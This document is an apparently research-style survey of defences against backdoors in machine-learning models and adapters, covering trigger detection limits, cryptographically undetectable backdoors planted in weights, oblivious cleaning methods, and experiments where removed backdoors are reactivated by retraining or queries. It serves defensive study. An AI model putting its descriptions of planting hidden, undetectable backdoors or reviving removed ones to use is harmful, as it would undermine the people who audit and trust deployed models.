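To find the edit, a defender usually has to find the trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues that this is impossible without assumptions about the data or the attack. In one of its examples, somebody pastes hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet and leaves the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on these pictures is more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appears in a picture of something else.

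Training on unmodified data can have the same effect. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers can make a CIFAR-10 classifier predict "deer". If a feature is any yes-or-no property of an input, a trigger is also a feature. A defender who knows nothing about where the features came from has no basis for removing a trigger such as a hat while keeping a natural feature such as antlers. This argument rests on examples rather than a proof, but it is persuasive when the defender has only the data.

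In the tennis ball example, there may also be no suitable edit. A classifier that ignored tennis balls completely could not recognise them, so removing this "backdoor" would necessarily damage the clean task.

Every defence therefore depends on assumptions that an attacker can try to violate. Some defences assume that the trigger is small or has a particular shape. Others assume that poisoned examples don't improve performance on clean data, but this can be false when those examples have correct labels. Some methods certify that no attack on a limited number of training examples will succeed. They assume that features found in many examples are enough for good accuracy, but many useful features are rare.

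The paper proposes a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be a model's average score on examples with a certain feature, after training on exactly k other examples that have it. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example improves the score. To estimate this for a small red square in 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data.

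If the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, as they assume, their algorithm can find the examples that contain it, with a theoretical guarantee. A faster approximation worked against a variety of standard attacks. They argue that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to flag the planted trigger instead. But clean data also has a strongest feature, so finding one doesn't show that an attack took place. The method also needs the training set, which someone who downloads a finished adapter usually doesn't have.

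### What examples of the trigger make possible

A defender who has examples of the trigger is in a much better position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attacks in which the model learns what counts as a trigger only from the labels of m training examples. If the attack works, training on those m examples has produced a model that recognises triggers. A defender with m labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and recognise triggers about as well. An attacker therefore can't use poisoned labels to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

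Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the key was a single input position, but both stayed at chance when the key made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem.

This is encouraging for adapters trained on mixed data. Lelle's classifier learned its backdoor from 25 poisoned examples and 546 clean ones, so a defender might need only a similar number. But the examples would have to be representative and correctly labelled, and access to the weights doesn't provide them. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing the rule from removing the behaviour. A defender who knows the rule can block triggered inputs or use them to estimate a direction to subtract, but has no guarantee that the subtraction will preserve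 the clean task.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Confirming that a removal worked is harder still. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, study an attacker who trains a classifier for somebody else. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. What they prove depends on what the tester can see:

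- **The tester can only submit inputs.** An attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier, assuming that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them.
- **The tester can also read the weights and the training data.** The proof covers two types of network with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights. For random Fourier features, it assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard. For random ReLU networks, it assumes that sparse PCA is hard, which means detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few of many noisy coordinates.

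In the second case, the attacker uses the agreed training method and data and tampers only with the random numbers. Checking the training data would therefore not reveal the backdoor.

These results mean that no efficient test can reliably certify that a model of the kind they cover has no backdoor. An efficient test that passed 99% of honestly trained models and only 1% of backdoored ones would distinguish the two groups almost perfectly, which contradicts the proof. A low attack success rate (ASR) shows only that the triggers the defender tried no longer work.

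One-layer random networks are very different from the models people use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the sparse PCA result to pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Its backdoor is a faint pattern in the weights of the final fully connected layers, with random noise added to hide it.

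A pretrained model has only one set of weights, so it is unclear what "indistinguishable from a clean model" should mean. Choudhary and colleagues compare the backdoored model with the original model with the same kind of noise added. They assume the original makes its predictions by a wide enough margin that the noise doesn't change them, so the noisy version also counts as clean. Distinguishing the noisy version from the backdoored model is then at least as hard as sparse PCA.

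On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 93.5% to 99.6% for three architectures. Across three datasets, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is random guessing. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to about 8 points, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. If the noise caused the drop, the noisy reference model doesn't behave exactly like the original. If the backdoor caused it, a defender who knew what accuracy to expect would have a clue that the model was backdoored. The proof also covers the limit of very large layers, so it doesn't give an exact guarantee for a network of a particular size.

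A backdoor can be undetectable and still be separable from the clean task. In the construction that works for any classifier, the original classifier stays intact, and a separate check runs beside it and overrides its answer when the input contains a trigger. Deleting the check would restore the original classifier exactly, but a tester who can only submit inputs has no efficient way to discover that the backdoor exists.

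These attackers also have more control than someone who only poisons data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suspect that poisoning usually leaves detectable statistical traces. But someone who uploads an adapter can write its weights directly, so the cryptographic results are relevant even if most known adapter backdoors come from mixed training data.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this approach to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to find them. Their methods use a suspect model's answers but leave an attacker little control over the final result.

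Suppose the correct answers are close to a linear function of n input numbers. The suspicious model is accurate on most inputs, but the attacker may have corrupted its answer for a particular input x*. To get a safe answer for x*, the defender

1. draws two random inputs that lie on a straight line with x*;
2. asks the model for its answers to those two inputs;
3. extends the line through the two answers to x*;
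4. repeats this many times and takes the median.

The method chooses the random inputs so that each one, taken alone, is typical and so unlikely to be among the few that the attacker corrupted. The defender needs no training data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n, whereas learning the function from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples.

However, small errors grow roughly in proportion to n. With n = 1,000, the basic theorem guarantees an answer within 1 unit of the ideal only if the model is accurate to within 0.00005 on most inputs. A second theorem reduces this growth when the noise in the correct answers is harmless, and a third covers polynomials, for which errors can grow much faster.

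The defender can rebuild a whole clean model if the correct function takes yes-or-no inputs and is close to a sum of patterns that are all reasonably strong. Any sufficiently accurate model must contain these patterns, whatever else the attacker added. The defender extracts a list of strong patterns from the suspicious model, then remeasures their strengths on trusted examples. The rebuilt model hardly depends on which accurate model the attacker supplied.

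These guarantees don't require the defender to trust the model, because the defender can test its average accuracy. They do require the defender to know that the task has a certain structure, and nobody has shown that judging film reviews or following instructions has it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show that no such method can work efficiently for every task. If the correct labels follow no pattern, the model's answers are no more useful than ordinary labelled examples, and cleaning the model takes about as much data as training a new one.

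A defender can also leave the model unchanged and try to flag triggered inputs as they arrive. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a game. The attacker chooses a function, receives a random trigger, and alters the function so that its output changes on the trigger but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender then receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which pair it has.

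The defender can relearn the original function from its outputs on random inputs, which rarely include altered ones, and compare the prediction with the actual output on the suspicious input. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is about

1 − (a constant)·VC·ε

or one half if that is larger. VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of inputs that functions of the given type can label in every possible way. For a type of model with a VC of one million, reliable defence requires a backdoor that affects far fewer than one input in a million. With limited computing power, defence is possible for any type of function that is efficient to learn. It is not possible for all functions that computers can evaluate efficiently, under cryptographic assumptions.

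Two simpler remedies, averaging over noisy inputs and fine-tuning on clean data, also have limits. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that averaging a classifier's outputs over noisy copies of an input can neutralise triggers that are small compared with the noise. But an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and adding more noise lowers accuracy. They also prove that an attacker can rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent never changes it. Clean fine-tuning therefore can't guarantee that a backdoor is removed, although a defender would presumably notice that training had no effect.

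### When the attacker increases the overlap

For ordinary networks, only experiments show how much clean accuracy remains after a backdoor is removed. Zhu and colleagues designed the defence BI-BAU to change the weights along the backdoor's direction while protecting the clean task. It alters clean images to push the backdoored model towards the wrong label while keeping their real content, then trains the model to label them correctly. The defender needs 5% of the clean training data but doesn't need to know the trigger or the attacker's target label.

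Across eight attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, BI-BAU cut the average ASR from 99.6% to 1.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 89.9% to 85.6%. The researchers then tested it on two backdoors after deliberately increasing their overlap with the clean task. During poisoned training, they pulled the features of triggered images towards those of clean images from the attacker's class. The table compares the results with those for the original versions:

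| Backdoor | ASR before and after | Clean accuracy before and after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adap-Blend, original | 84.9% → 2.5% | 90.6% → 82.8% | 7.8 |
| Adap-Blend, aligned features | 81.4% → 2.3% | 92.5% → 74.8% | 17.7 |
| Adap-Patch, original | 88.0% → 14.9% | 90.7% → 80.4% | 10.3 |
| Adap-Patch, aligned features | 92.2% → 9.6% | 92.3% → 74.8% | 17.5 |

With aligned features, removal lowered clean accuracy by 17.6 points on average, about twice as much as for the original versions. Attack success rates after removal were similar or lower, so the accuracy losses can be compared fairly directly. This supports the idea that an attacker can make removal more damaging by increasing feature overlap, without visibly lowering clean accuracy beforehand.

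But the 17.6-point loss came from one defence, and the lowest possible loss may be smaller. For the original versions, fine-tuning with the real trigger reduced the ASR to zero and lowered clean accuracy by about 3.5 points. Without the same test on the aligned versions, it's unclear how much of the extra loss was unavoidable and how much came from not knowing the trigger.

### Backdoors that return

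A low ASR after removal can also be temporary. Zhu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could reactivate ten backdoors that defences had apparently removed. In one test, the attacker briefly retrained the repaired model on data that included a few poisoned examples. In the other, the attacker could only submit inputs and observe the answers. These are the average ASRs:

| Defence | After removal | After brief retraining | After the query-only attack |
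|---|---|---|---|
| SAU | 10.8% | 77.7% | 45.7% |
| BTI-DBF | 25.5% | 68.3% | 56.2% |
| RNP | 27.2% | 53.0% | 44.8% |
| ANP | 17.1% | 51.4% | 45.0% |
| PAM | 12.9% | 45.2% | 30.7% |
| BI-BAU | 3.9% | 12.5% | 5.8% |
| Fine-tuning with the real trigger | 0.4% | 10.0% | 1.5% |

An attacker who can retrain a model could also give it a new backdoor, so the retraining result matters only in comparison with a clean model. Zhu and colleagues report that clean models were highly resistant to the same retraining, so the repaired models probably kept something that made the old backdoor easier to relearn. The query-only attack is the more practical threat because it doesn't require changing the model.

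Even knowing the trigger doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning fully removes a backdoor. Fine-tuning with the real trigger cut the Reflection backdoor's attack success rate to 2.6%, but brief retraining raised it again to 70.8%. After BI-BAU, the rate for the same backdoor rose only to 11.6% with retraining.

A removal can also be checked by looking inside the model. Zhu and colleagues scored how closely each repaired model's internal activity resembled the backdoored model's, from 0 to 1. For the simple patch backdoor, SAU scored 0.17, which suggests a thorough removal, and ANP scored 0.62. But brief retraining restored the backdoor to an ASR of 97% after SAU and only 4% after ANP. Because the two tests gave such different results, neither is enough to confirm that a backdoor is gone.

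### Marks that owners want to keep

Some developers instead want a backdoor that nobody can remove, so that they can prove ownership if somebody steals their model. They train the model to give unusual answers to secret inputs, and those answers serve as a watermark. *SEW* (2026) describes such watermarks as a benign use of backdoors, with the same weaknesses as other backdoors. A thief with access to the weights can remove many of these watermarks by fine-tuning or pruning the model with a little clean data.

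In *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020) attribute the loss of watermarks in copied models to the separation between the watermark and the normal task. In a small digit classifier, they found that watermarked inputs activated different and fewer neurons than ordinary ones. They also constructed an example in which the same neuron served both the watermark and the task. A copy trained on that model's answers to ordinary inputs still lacked the watermark, so sharing a neuron wasn't enough to protect it.

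Training with the soft nearest neighbour loss made the features of watermarked and ordinary inputs similar. This lowered the accuracy of the owner's model by less than 0.81 percentage points on average. Stolen copies kept more than 38% of the watermarked answers on average, compared with less than 10% for earlier methods. The owner could then prove ownership with 95% confidence in fewer than 100 queries, but the copies still lost most of the watermarked answers. The test also involved copying a model's answers, not editing its weights.

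Later work made watermarks look less secure. *Neural Dehydration* (2023) reports a method that erased all ten mainstream watermarks tested, using less than 2% of the training data or none at all. The method recovers the watermark from the model's internals and then removes it through further training. The stolen models kept at least 90% of their usefulness. Because this figure covers all ten watermarks together, it doesn't show how much more usefulness a model loses when the watermark is entangled with its normal task.

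### Which guarantees hold

| What is guaranteed | Under which assumptions |
|---|---|
| Deleting an adapter removes its backdoor | The base model is clean, and the defender accepts losing what the adapter learned about the clean task |
| Subtracting the backdoor's weight change preserves clean outputs | Outputs change in proportion to the weights, the backdoor is perfectly hidden, and the defender knows the weight change |
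| A defender can find the poisoned training examples | The trigger is the strongest feature, and the defender has the training set |
| A defender can learn which inputs are triggers | The rule entered only through poisoned labels, and the defender has as many representative labelled examples as the attacker used |
| A defender can get safe answers without detecting the backdoor | The model is accurate on average, and the task and its inputs have a suitable known structure |
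| A defender can flag a triggered input | The trigger is random, and the backdoor affects few enough inputs for that type of model |
| No efficient test can reliably rule out a backdoor | The relevant cryptographic problems are hard, and the attacker can use one of the constructions covered by the proofs |

When a LoRA adapter has learned a backdoor and a clean task together, deleting the adapter is the only method here that is guaranteed to remove the backdoor without further assumptions about the task or the attack. No edit has yet been proven to remove the backdoor and keep the rest of what the adapter learned.
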